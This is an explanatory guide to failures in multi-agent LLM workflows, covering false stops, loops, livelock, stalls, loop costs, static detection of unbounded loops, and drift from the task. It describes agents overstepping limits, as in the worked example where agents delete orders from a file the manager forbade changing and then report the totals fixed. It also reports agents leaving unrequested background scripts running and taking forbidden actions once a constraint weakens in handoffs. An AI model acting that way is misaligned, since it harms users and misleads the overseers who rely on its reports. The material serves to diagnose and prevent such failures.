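Cemri and colleagues suggest that missed termination is especially damaging because it appeared only in failed runs. Their percentages correspond to four of 38 failed runs and none of 22 successful ones. This is weak evidence, since a split like that would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

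The models are also old. They include GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama, and the newest came out in early 2025. Most of the systems also used pipelines or supervisors rather than handoffs. MAST is a useful list of failures to look for, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often they will occur in a peer-to-peer workflow built on current models.

### Who may end the run

The risk of a false stop depends on which agents can end the run and whether anything checks their decision. The figures below assume that three agents share 20 turns about equally and that each decision has an independent 2% chance of error.

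| Stopping right | Chance of a false stop | Extra model calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent | 33% | None | Every turn is a risk |
| One designated agent, acting on seven turns | 13% | None | The run can't finish until that agent gets a turn |
| A majority vote after every turn | 2.3% | Up to three per turn | The voters may share the same mistake |
| Any agent proposes, and a verifier confirms | 0.8% | One per proposal | A poor verifier accepts bad work or keeps rejecting good work |

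The figures for the vote and the verifier are best cases, since real agents' errors overlap.

Designating one agent to end the run is an easy improvement, but the evidence for it is mixed. In ChatDev, the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive had agreed. Cemri and colleagues changed the prompts so that only superiors could end a conversation, and the system then solved 11 of 32 programming tasks, up from eight. They also told the tester to cover special cases, which may have helped just as much. A second version repeated the work until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. It solved 13 tasks, but it also gave the agents more chances to fix their code.

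In a separate test with 200 school maths problems and six repetitions, researchers replaced a two-agent chat with a team of three in which only a verifier could end the conversation. The score rose from 84.75% to 85.5% with GPT-4, which was not a significant improvement, and from 84.25% to 88.83% with GPT-4o. However, the original two agents scored 89.75% with GPT-4 and 89% with GPT-4o when given a clearer prompt that included a verification step, so the new team had no advantage over better instructions.

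The designated agent can also be a person. In a literature-search example from AG2, a human administrator reviews the summary and types "TERMINATE" to end the run. This makes sense when a mistake would be serious and someone is available to check the work.

Votes have a different problem, because agents may agree too easily. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, Becker (2024) found that agents often reached a consensus within the first two turns of a discussion. If they can't agree, a vote may never end the run. Becker describes an earlier negotiation system that used a classifier to label a discussion as ongoing, completed or unlikely to reach agreement. Any workflow that relies on consensus should also have a way to end when agreement is unlikely.

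It is usually best to end a run when an agent proposes stopping and a verifier confirms that the work is finished. This adds a model call only when an agent proposes to stop, and if the verifier wrongly rejects finished work, the agents can submit it again. But the verifier has to do more than read the result and comment. Many verifiers in the MAST traces made only superficial checks, although their prompts asked for thorough ones. In one case, a chess program passed review because it compiled, even though nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

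A verifier's confidence is weak evidence that its verdict is correct. In another run, an agent reviewed a correct solution, reported an arithmetic error that didn't exist, rated its confidence at 10 out of 10, and then kept its own wrong answer.

### A worked stopping rule

The planner, coder and reviewer writing the function for customer totals could use the following rule. Only the reviewer has the `submit` tool. Each submission must identify a version of the function, name a test for each requirement and list any decision the user's request left open. After every turn, the program checks the table from the top and applies the first row that fits.

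| Condition | Program's action | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An agent asks the user a question, or a submission lists an unsettled decision | Sends the question to the user and pauses | Waiting for the user |
| The planner reports that the task is impossible, and the verifier agrees | Ends the run and returns the reason | Impossible |
| The reviewer submits a version that passes the program's tests, and the verifier accepts it | Ends the run and returns that version | Finished |
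| The run has reached a turn, time or token limit | Ends the run and returns the last version that passed the tests, marked as incomplete | Stopped at a limit |
| Anything else, including a rejected submission | Adds the reason for any rejection to the history and starts another turn | None yet |

The program checks for a finished result before it checks the turn limit, so a good submission on the last permitted turn still counts. A reply without a tool call falls into the last row, so if the coder writes that the code is ready but doesn't hand it over, the program prompts the coder again.

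The verifier should run on a different model from the reviewer. It receives the user's request, any answers from the user, the function and the test output. It doesn't receive the agents' conversation, where the reviewer may already have declared the work correct.

Under this rule, the reviewer would ask the user its question about cancelled orders at turn 3, and the run would pause. Suppose the user wants cancelled orders left out. Customer 1041's total of £340 included a cancelled order for £90, so the program's test now checks for £250. If the coder still submits £340 and the reviewer accepts it, the test rejects the submission before any other model has to judge it.

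If the reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly submitting on each of its seven turns, the tests catch 80% of those mistakes, and the verifier catches half of the rest, then about 1.4% of runs end in a false stop. These rates are illustrative, but they show that the checks can help a great deal without being fully independent.

A developer using AutoGen could implement this rule with `FunctionalTermination`, which applies the developer's own test to the latest messages and could end the run only after both checks had passed. The built-in condition that ends a run after a named function would not work, because it tests only the function's name, so a `submit` call that returned an error would apparently end the run too.

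## Loops and stalls

Under the stopping rule for the planner, coder and reviewer, any turn that fits no other row leads to another turn, so agents that never produce an acceptable submission continue until the run reaches a limit. By then the user has paid for every turn, and the recorded outcome doesn't show what went wrong. Vinay (2025) notes in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that looping and stalling have no failure signal of their own, so they tend to show up as timeouts or unexplained deadlocks. To fix the cause, a developer has to work out which pattern the agents fell into.

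### Telling a loop from useful iteration

Agents are in a loop when they return to the same point and nothing relevant to the task has changed since they were last there. Agents often need to repeat steps, and a long run can still make progress. The 1,000 agents that Zhang and colleagues describe worked for more than a day and finished with a checked proof.

| What happens in a cycle | What has changed | Judgement |
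|---|---|---|
| The coder leaves out cancelled orders, and a failing test passes | The function meets one more requirement | Useful iteration |
| A second fix fails too, but with a different error | The agents can rule out one explanation | Useful iteration |
| The coder shortens the variable names, then lengthens them again | Nothing, because the code is back to an earlier version | Loop |
| The reviewer rewords its objection, and the coder rewords its reply | Only the conversation | Loop |
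| The coder splits the function into three files, then into five | The code, but no requirement | Loop |

Simple tests for repetition only approximate this judgement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a loop as the same action, with the same inputs, recurring within a set number of steps. Taken literally, this definition would flag a coder for running the same tests before and after a fix. In a trace from *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), an agent writes a patch, runs the tests, tries a different fix and runs the tests again. The second test run is useful because the code has changed. The definition would also miss the reworded objections and the repeated splitting of files, because the agents never repeat an action exactly.

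Loop & Retry's *Multi-agent livelock* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends judging progress from the shared state of the work, not from the transcript. This catches agents that talk without changing anything. To catch agents that keep changing variable names back and forth, a program must compare the code with every earlier version, since each version differs from the one just before it. Comparing versions would not catch the coder that keeps splitting files, which requires a measure of the task itself, such as the number of requirements met.

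### Two agents that keep returning work

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a parcel that never arrived. The delivery agent can't issue refunds, so it hands the case to the refund agent. The refund agent can refund only lost parcels, so it hands the case back to ask whether this one is lost. The delivery agent reports that the tracking page still lists the parcel as in transit, and returns the case because the customer wants a refund. The refund agent still has no proof of loss, so it hands the case back again.

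Both agents are following their instructions, and both have chosen a sensible next agent. They loop because the workflow has no rule for when a late parcel counts as lost, so better routing wouldn't help. Treating parcels as lost after 14 days would end the loop, as would sending the question to a person.

Programmers call this livelock, a state in which processes keep acting but make no progress. Loop & Retry warns that a limit on each agent's own repetitions can't detect it. If the program stops any agent that makes more than five tool calls in a turn, and each agent here makes two, the agents could pass the case back and forth a hundred times without reaching the limit. Only a count across the whole team would detect it.

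Anthropic observes that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have difficulty as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. The refund case may be an example, because a tool that checked whether a parcel was lost would have to return an answer, whereas a peer can hand back the whole case. A hierarchy alone doesn't prevent this, since the supervisor in the simulated factory also sent work back and forth until time ran out. Repetition was also common in the MAST traces.

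### Polite messages that never end

Agents may also keep exchanging messages after the work is finished because each message prompts a reply. *MARG* (2024) describes a case in a team of agents that reviews scientific papers. The leader thanked the other agents for their feedback, they replied that it was welcome, and the leader thanked them for their responses. The program ran an agent's model whenever a message arrived and always sent the result back to the leader, so an agent could not receive thanks without answering.

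Some models are more prone to this than others. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into habits typical of that model, whatever the topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, another model rated Nemotron's agreement with its partner at 0.84 and Grok 4.1's at 0.12. Habits also spread between models, with GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite making their partners noticeably more flattering.

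These debates had no task to finish and always lasted 20 turns, so they can't show how often agents with a task would fail to stop. But they suggest that a team should repeat its tests for endless politeness after changing even one agent's model.

A conversation can also continue indefinitely while producing new material. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) told two agents on Discord to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days and designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for. A test for repeated messages would probably not have flagged this conversation.

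The researchers devised this experiment after a false alarm. Two agents had seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Checking what started each turn can help show whether a long exchange is a loop.

Another of their tests produced a loop that a turn limit would not have stopped. A researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file for staleness. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" Its turn ended normally, but the scripts kept running on the server. A program that ends a run should therefore also end any processes the agents have started.

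### Agents that all wait

In a stall, every agent may have a good reason not to act. Suppose the planner waits for the reviewer's list of special cases before finishing the plan, the reviewer waits for the code before writing the list, and the coder waits for the finished plan before writing the code. In a group chat, this stall can look like a loop because the selector keeps naming speakers and each one writes that it is waiting.

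*SyncPlan* (2026), a method for coordinating agents, represents dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to any agent it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, no agent in the loop can proceed. The program checks continually for loops and requests a new plan from a coordinator when it finds one.

This works because agents in *SyncPlan* follow plans with explicit instructions to wait for one another. Agents in an ordinary conversation write that they are waiting, but the program can't draw the graph unless their messages have a field for what they need and from whom. The graph also doesn't show stalls that don't form a circle, such as when the coder is waiting for a user who has gone home.

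*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measured how often models get stuck on a classic computer science problem. Five philosophers sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, everyone holds one fork and waits for another. The table shows how often the philosophers got stuck this way or ran out of time before all of them had eaten enough, when copies of one model played all five.

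| Model | Stuck when all act at once | Stuck when they act in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

Random choices did better than every model when all the philosophers acted at once, probably because copies of a model given the same prompt tend to reason the same way and reach for the same fork, while random players rarely all do so.

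The right-hand column is more relevant to group chats and handoffs, where agents act one at a time. Taking turns removed the problem for most models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still got stuck in 60% of games. In those games, it chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, compared with about 11% for Gemini in games that went well. Its philosophers mostly alternated between waiting and reaching for forks they couldn't get, and nobody put a fork down. An agent that waits too readily can therefore stall a workflow even when it has the turn.

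Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero when the prompt told neighbouring philosophers to reach for different sides first. It also fell to zero when the agents exchanged three rounds of messages before acting, but a single round made almost no difference. The extra messages took four to five times as many model calls, while the prompt change added almost none.

GPT-5.2 got stuck much less often than Gemini under identical rules, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far in concluding that the protocol determines the outcome, not the model's capability. They also tested the changed prompts and extra messages only on Gemini, with 20 games for each. But a clear rule about who goes first is so easy to add that it's worth having whichever model a team uses.

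### A reviewer that never accepts

A reviewer and a coder can exchange work indefinitely even if every objection is reasonable. Suppose the reviewer asks for an error message when the orders file is missing. The coder adds one, and the reviewer objects that the function is now too long. The coder shortens it by removing the message, and the reviewer asks for the message again. Loop & Retry describes the same pattern, in which each fix triggers a different check while every step looks correct. To end the loop, somebody has to decide which requirement matters more.

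A reviewer may also raise its standard with each review. Once the totals are right, it asks for better comments, then for more speed, then for a log file. Fixing the list of requirements at the start of the run prevents this, because the reviewer can then reject work only for failing an item on the list.

Even without either fault, some runs will be long by chance. Suppose a cycle consists of one turn by the coder and one by the reviewer, and the reviewer accepts the work with probability *p* in each cycle, independently of earlier cycles. The chance that a run is unfinished after *n* cycles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the mean length is 1/*p* cycles. If *p* is 25%, the mean is four cycles, and 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of runs are unfinished after ten. Those runs would look stuck, even though each still has a 25% chance of finishing in the next cycle.

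Suppose the reviewer can never accept one task in ten, perhaps because two requirements conflict. The other nine still take four cycles on average, but the tenth never ends, so the mean length over all tasks is infinite unless a hard bound limits the number of cycles.

| Limit on cycles | Possible tasks cut off, as a share of all runs | Mean cycles per run | Unfinished runs in which the task is impossible |
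|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.4% | 3.2 | 32% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 4.4 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 5.6 | 97% |
| None | 0% | Infinite | All |

Raising the limit from ten cycles to twenty rescues about 4.8% of runs but adds 1.2 cycles to the average run, or about 25 extra cycles for each run rescued. Raising it from five to ten adds only about seven cycles for each run rescued. After ten rejections, two-thirds of the remaining tasks are impossible, so asking a person to look at the requirements will usually be a better use of money than ten more attempts.

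Real acceptance rates are unlikely to stay constant. They should rise over time if the coder learns from each objection, but not if it keeps making the same mistake. A team can check this in its logs by calculating, for each cycle, what share of the runs that reach it are accepted in that cycle. In the example with impossible tasks, that share falls from 22.5% in the first cycle to about 8% in the eleventh. A similar fall in real logs would suggest that some tasks are much harder than others or that the agents are repeating themselves, and either would be a good reason to lower the limit.

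### What a loop costs

Agents reread the growing history just as a model selector does, so later turns use more tokens than earlier ones. Suppose the user's request is 500 tokens and every turn adds another 500. The agents read 500 tokens on the first turn, 1,000 on the second, and 250 × *n* × (*n* + 1) in total over *n* turns.

The average run lasts four cycles, or eight turns, and its agents read 18,000 tokens. In a run that reaches a limit of 20 cycles, the agents take 40 turns and read 410,000 tokens, nearly 23 times as many for five times the turns. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, the reading costs 14 cents in the short run and $3.28 in the long one, and writing the messages adds 16 cents and 80 cents. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently read.

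Impossible tasks therefore use a larger share of the tokens than their number suggests. If one task in ten is impossible and the limit is 20 cycles, the average run reads about 67,000 tokens, and the impossible tasks account for about 61% of the total. With a limit of ten cycles, the average falls to about 32,000 tokens and their share to about a third.

A loop's duration is a poor guide to its cost. The nine-day conversation on Discord used only about 60,000 tokens, according to Shapira and colleagues. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a much shorter case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A single accounting agent met a corrupted value in a ledger and kept trying to correct it, making more than 15,000 paid API calls (requests to other software) in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. That is over $3 a call, the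 price of reading roughly 400,000 tokens with Fable 5.2, so the calls must have been unusually expensive. The story is second-hand and concerns one agent, but it shows how little time a person may have to intervene.

### Searching source code for missing limits

Some loops come from the program rather than from anything the agents write. In one issue that Rehman and colleagues collected, several agents working in parallel kept repeating their tasks, and the agent that should have combined the results never ran. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 faults in agent software. They give the link between execution loops and incorrect termination conditions as an example of the associations they looked for.

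In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for such faults on a large scale. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions, or keeps enlarging the stored history, with no effective limit. A feedback path is a route through the program that leads back to where it began. For example, the program may add a model's reply to the history and then call the model again with the longer history.

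The analyzer IAL-Scan reads source code without running it. One fault it found was in an assistant published by NVIDIA, which calls a model inside a loop. If the reply is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. If the model kept returning nothing, the assistant would keep calling it.

The analyzer first records the relevant parts of the program, here the loop, the model call, the addition to the history and the exit. It then connects them in a graph and looks for circular paths that a real request could reach. The developer's code for a group chat often has no visible loop, because the framework does the repeating. The researchers therefore described how eight frameworks behave, including AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK, so that the analyzer can add hidden connections such as handoffs.

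For each circular path, the analyzer then checks what determines whether the loop continues and whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, and a limit on only part of the path isn't enough. For instance, a coder may be limited to ten turns per call, while an outer loop calls it again whenever an evaluator rejects the code. The coder's count restarts with each call, so nothing limits the outer loop.

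Hou and colleagues ran the analyzer on 6,549 public repositories of Python agent software. It found 340 candidate failures, which the language model GPT-5.5 narrowed to 74. Manual review confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six had effective limits in places where the analyzer had trouble finding them, such as a framework's default settings.

| Type of failure | Confirmed cases | Projects |
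|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the process without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The 14 multi-agent chats are the most relevant to peer-to-peer workflows. Turn limits are standard in the main frameworks, so the developers of these chats probably left them out or set them up incorrectly.

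The 68 cases are flaws in source code, and nobody measured how often they make agents loop in practice. A chat that ends only when an agent writes a stop phrase may end correctly a thousand times before it fails once. A chat with a limit of 100 turns would pass the check even if its agents exchanged only thanks in 95 of them. Hou and colleagues excluded such loops, in which the code is sound but the conversation makes no progress, because this kind of loop can't be detected from source code.

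The 47 projects are 0.7% of the repositories, but that isn't a reliable failure rate for projects either. Many of the repositories may not contain a multi-agent chat, and the study doesn't report how many contain one. IAL-Scan also missed at least seven failures, including multi-agent conversations without effective limits. The researchers had GPT-5.5 search for the same fault, once as a coding agent with access to the whole repository and once by reading files one at a time, and confirmed the seven failures when they reviewed the extra alerts.

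Seven is a minimum, because this check covered only the 264 projects in which the analyzer had found a candidate and would have missed any failure in the other 6,285. GPT-5.5's filtering also varied somewhat between runs. Over three runs on the same candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

A team without a specialised analyzer can still find many of these failures by asking a coding agent to look for feedback paths that no limit covers. In the study, the coding agent found 50 of the 68 failures, although it hit a time limit or an error in 75 of the 264 projects. It also raised many false alarms, so a developer would have to check each report by tracing the path and looking for a limit that would end it.

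## Drift from the task

Agents can stay within a run's limits, avoid loops and still answer the wrong question. They produce new work, pass their tests and submit a result, and the program records a normal finish. The MAST taxonomy calls this task derailment.

### From an explanation to an altered file

Suppose a shop manager writes, "The March totals for some customers look too high. Tell me why. Don't change the orders file, because the auditors are using it." Five agents share the work through handoffs: a planner, an analyst, a data engineer, a tester, and a writer who explains the findings to the user.

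| Turn | Agent | What it does | What it writes when it hands off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Plans to find the cause and then explain it | To the analyst: "Find out what is inflating the March totals. Best to leave the file alone for now." |
| 2 | Analyst | Finds nine cancelled orders in the totals | To the data engineer: "Nine cancelled orders are inflating the March totals and need to come out." |
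| 3 | Data engineer | Deletes the nine orders from the file | To the tester: "Check that the totals leave out cancelled orders." |
| 4 | Tester | Confirms the March totals and finds the same problem in April | To the data engineer: "April needs the same fix." |
| 5 | Data engineer | Cleans up April and writes a script that deletes cancelled orders every month | To the tester: "Please test the script." |
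| 6 | Tester | Runs the tests, which pass, and submits | Nothing. The run ends with "The March and April totals are now correct." |

The manager gets new totals, no explanation and an altered file in the middle of an audit.

The planner began the drift by turning a prohibition into advice. The analyst then left the prohibition out and changed the job from explaining to repairing. The data engineer treated the analyst's message as its task, and the tester checked that there were no cancelled orders, so a pass meant the work met the new goal, not the manager's. Routing reinforced the change because deleting orders is work for a data engineer and a tester. Those two passed it between them, and the writer never got a turn. A selector in a group chat would probably have done the same, because the conversation was by then about deleting orders.

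After turn 2, before the data engineer started, comparing the handoff with the request would have caught the change. The analyst had already found the cause, so the only remaining work was to tell the manager, but the handoff included a step the manager had forbidden. A comparison after turn 1 might have missed the problem because the planner's message still mentioned leaving the file alone, and one after turn 3 would have been too late to protect the file.

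### How a requirement becomes a suggestion

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for a safety constraint that weakens during a run. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how handoffs cause this. In one of their tasks, a reviewer correctly found that a summary for a vendor lacked the security approval it needed. The handoff described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent asked to send the summary.

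All 1,296 episodes started with a correct finding like this one. When the handoff included the full finding, the constraint never weakened and no agent chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the unresolved approval for the next agent to resolve, the constraint weakened in 76.7% of cases and the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. After a simulated chain of summaries, those figures were 97.2% and 31.9%.

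These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. The researchers designed the handoffs to put pressure on the constraint, and they told the acting agent to trust the handoff and not to let mere caveats stop it. A single model call also simulated the whole chain of summaries. Still, the experiment shows that a constraint can stop working while the text still mentions it, so a program that only searches handoffs for the word "approval" would miss this failure.

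Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, ran chains of eight agents. Each agent played one round of a small text game with hidden rules, then left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. For all six models tested, the chain learned less than a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered them all. By the end, the chain had reached roughly the level that the single agent reached after four rounds.

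Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could also read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference, which suggests that access to the record matters more than a better prompt. However, Liu's agents had to discover the rules, while the planner only had to copy the manager's written prohibition.

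Invented details can spread in the same way. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes conversations in which a detail the model made up persisted over several turns and led to a wrong answer. Removing the model's earlier replies from the history partly restored its performance.

### Problem drift in long debates

Becker had described "problem drift" in 2024 as a failure of agents in long discussions to keep to strict task requirements. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, then measured it in debates between agents. They define it as a systematic decline in performance from round to round as the agents gradually diverge from the initial task, and they calculate the change in each round *r* as:

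FOCUSᵣ = M(ŷ⁽ʳ⁾, y) − M(ŷ⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾, y)

Here ŷ⁽ʳ⁾ is the agents' answer after round *r*, y is the reference answer, and M is a score from 0 to 1. A debate has drifted over several rounds if the changes in score add up to less than zero. The scores in between cancel out, so this means the later answer scores lower than the earlier one.

Three agents with different expert roles discussed each problem for seven rounds and voted on an answer in every round. The main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten tasks.

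| Task | Better after round 7 than round 1 | Worse after round 7 than round 1 | Drifting debates that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 26.5% | 69.5% | 19.8% |
| Summarising news | 37.9% | 54.1% | 19.0% |
| Translation | 13.2% | 69.9% | 8.5% |
| Questions that need several steps | 3.7% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 6.8% | 8.6% | 39.4% |
| Algebra problems | 3.8% | 4.7% | 39.1% |
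| Graduate-level science | 8.1% | 8.7% | 23.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 4.0% | 8.7% | 25.9% |
| Moral judgements | 5.7% | 8.2% | 45.4% |
| Following exact instructions | 6.1% | 11.8% | 44.7% |

On every task, more debates got worse than got better. The share of debates that drifted at any point, including those that later recovered, ranged from 7% on the multi-step questions to 89% on paraphrasing.

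The high rates for paraphrasing, summarising and translation overstate the problem, because the score on those tasks measures similarity to a reference text, so a slight rewording can count as drift. On a multiple-choice question, a fall in the score means that the agents gave up a correct answer. But they may have been working on the right question and reasoned badly, which is a different fault from the one that altered the orders file.

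The human review supports that distinction. Eight experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and could mark several causes for each. They marked a lack of progress in 35%, poor feedback in 26%, a lack of clarity in 25% and a failure to comply with the task in only 21%. In 17% they found none of the listed errors. Agents that had already settled on an answer often kept proposing small changes, some of which made it worse. In 99% of debates the agents first agreed within two rounds. Stopping then would have prevented much of the drift, but also the improvements that some debates made later.

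To detect drift without a reference answer, Becker and colleagues had a model judge compare the answers from consecutive rounds. On the exam questions, the judge caught 57% of the drifting rounds, but only 15% of its alarms were correct, mainly because few rounds drifted. The published rates imply that about 24 rounds in 1,000 drifted, and that the judge would catch 14 of them and raise 78 false alarms.

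They also tested two corrections on 373 exam questions. Without correction, an average of 49 debates drifted. Adding an agent that gave feedback after a drifting round reduced this to about 40 (19% fewer), and rerunning the round instead reduced it to about 36 (27% fewer). The researchers' headline figure for the feedback agent is 31%, which they attribute to weaker agents. In this test, the program decided when to intervene by using reference answers, which a real workflow doesn't have. When the judge made that decision instead, rerunning rounds cut the accuracy lost over seven rounds from 4.65 points to 2.59.

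Every agent spoke in every round, so these results show drift in long discussions rather than an effect of free routing. The agents could read only the previous round, which may have contributed to the drift.

### Wrong framing that survives correction

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied why debating agents fail to recover from mistakes. They ran 7,300 tasks from eight datasets on subjects including finance, medicine, ethics and programming, usually with three, five or seven agents. In most tasks, the agents answered independently in the first round, then read each other's answers and revised their own for up to four more rounds. Of the 3,543 runs that ended with a wrong answer, the researchers analysed the 3,211 that lasted more than one round.

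Language models labelled the errors in each failed run, and one run could have several. In 62.1% of failed runs, the agents kept a wrong framing of the problem after a correction or a competing interpretation had appeared. In 59.6%, they reached a premature consensus, agreeing on an answer without checking it independently. The automatic labels matched human labels well on a sample of 200 runs.

Both figures are shares of failed runs only. To check whether successful debates had the same faults, the researchers labelled 500 of them and compared them with failures from the same six datasets. Wrong framing persisted in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes, and premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. The labelling may explain part of these gaps, because the prompt for failed runs presupposed a failure while the prompt for successful runs hid the outcome.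 It is unlikely to explain differences this large on its own.

The 62.1% is not a rate of drift either, because a wrong framing can be present from the first answer. It is better evidence of what happens once a group has the wrong goal. When the first majority was wrong, the group ended with the right answer only about a third of the time. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but giving agents access to relevant documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Similarly, rereading the manager's message might have saved the orders file, but a second tester probably would not have.

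These debates also ran in rounds, so they do not show whether free routing makes wrong framing more or less common. The researchers did not study agents that work mainly through shared files.

### A copy of the request that no agent can change

A program can store the user's request and add it to every agent's prompt, outside the history that agents summarise and rewrite. This uses few tokens and guarantees that each agent receives the original wording. Only the user should be able to change the stored request, and the program must add those changes, or the agents will follow an outdated request.

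Sun and colleagues provide indirect support. They took 64 damaged handoffs and restored the full description of what was blocking the action, including who could resolve it and what the agent could safely do instead. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the label that marked the problem as a blocker also reduced the rate to zero, while adding only the missing condition left it at 73.4%. The agents had been told to obey explicit blockers, which partly explains the effect. It still makes sense to list prohibitions separately from the rest of the request and label them as binding.

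An agent can drift from a goal that is still in its prompt. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to maximise a simulated fund's profits while other messages urged them to favour low-emission companies. Newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps when they started from scratch. When they took over a history in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had drifted, several drifted too, although the instruction to maximise profits was still in their prompt. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

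In a related test, some models invested new money correctly but did not sell the shares that their predecessor had wrongly bought. An agent that noticed the manager's prohibition at turn 5 might likewise stop deleting orders without restoring those already deleted. The experiment shows that a fixed copy can fail but not how often, because all the models in the takeover test inherited the same drifting history and newer models may do better.

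Repeating the request also has a limited effect. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports tests in which a simulated user gave a model its instructions a piece at a time. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the whole instruction at once and 59.1 when it received the pieces separately. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised the score only to 65.3. One cause the researchers identified is that models rely too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers, and repeating the request does not remove those answers.

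### Comparing the work with the request during the run

The simplest periodic remedy is to restate the goal. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, did this at turns 4 and 7 of simulated customer-service conversations in which three small or mid-sized open models played the customer. The reminders generally brought the models' behaviour closer to that of GPT-4.1, the reference model, and another model rated the replies as better aligned with the customer's goal, though drift sometimes resumed later. Difference from GPT-4.1 is only a rough measure of drift from the task.

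It takes a model or a person to judge whether the current work still serves the request. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, built a steering agent for this. It reads the goal and the work so far, quickly decides whether to intervene, and writes a correction only if it does. They trained it by comparing how runs ended with and without its interventions. In a five-role system that answered questions by searching for information, the trained version raised performance by 5.34 points, but the same kind of supervision without training lowered it.

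A general-purpose model told to "keep the others on track" may therefore not help. It may miss drift or interrupt agents whose detour is necessary. Becker and colleagues' judge raised false alarms, which could cause such interruptions.

The timing of a check matters as much as the choice of judge. A check every five turns would have reached the orders file two turns after the deletion. Checking at each handoff, and again before any action that is hard to undo, would have caught the problem in time. Sun and colleagues tested a narrow check of this kind by prompting the agent to verify its authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but the handoffs were as misleading as before, so any later agent without the same prompt would inherit the problem.

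### A reviewer that starts fresh

A reviewer that has not read the agents' conversation has no earlier answer of its own to defend. Pitre and colleagues recommend reconsidering the question independently when a group has the wrong framing. The test with piecemeal instructions also indirectly supports a fresh start, since GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces together in a new conversation, far higher than when it got reminders in the old one.

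Direct tests of fresh reviewers are less encouraging. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. On a measure that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, a fresh session scored 28.6% and a repeated review in the original session scored 21.7%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh session. The fresh reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors. Song could not verify that all the records were unedited model output, so even these differences should be treated with caution.

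Song's fresh reviewer also received only the finished work, without the request. That is enough to find a bug or a contradiction, but not to tell whether the agents solved the wrong problem. A reviewer that saw only the cleaned-up orders file and its passing tests would have had good reason to approve them. To detect the drift, it would have needed the manager's message and a list of the agents' changes. A summary from the tester would have been a poor substitute, because it would have described the job as correcting the totals.

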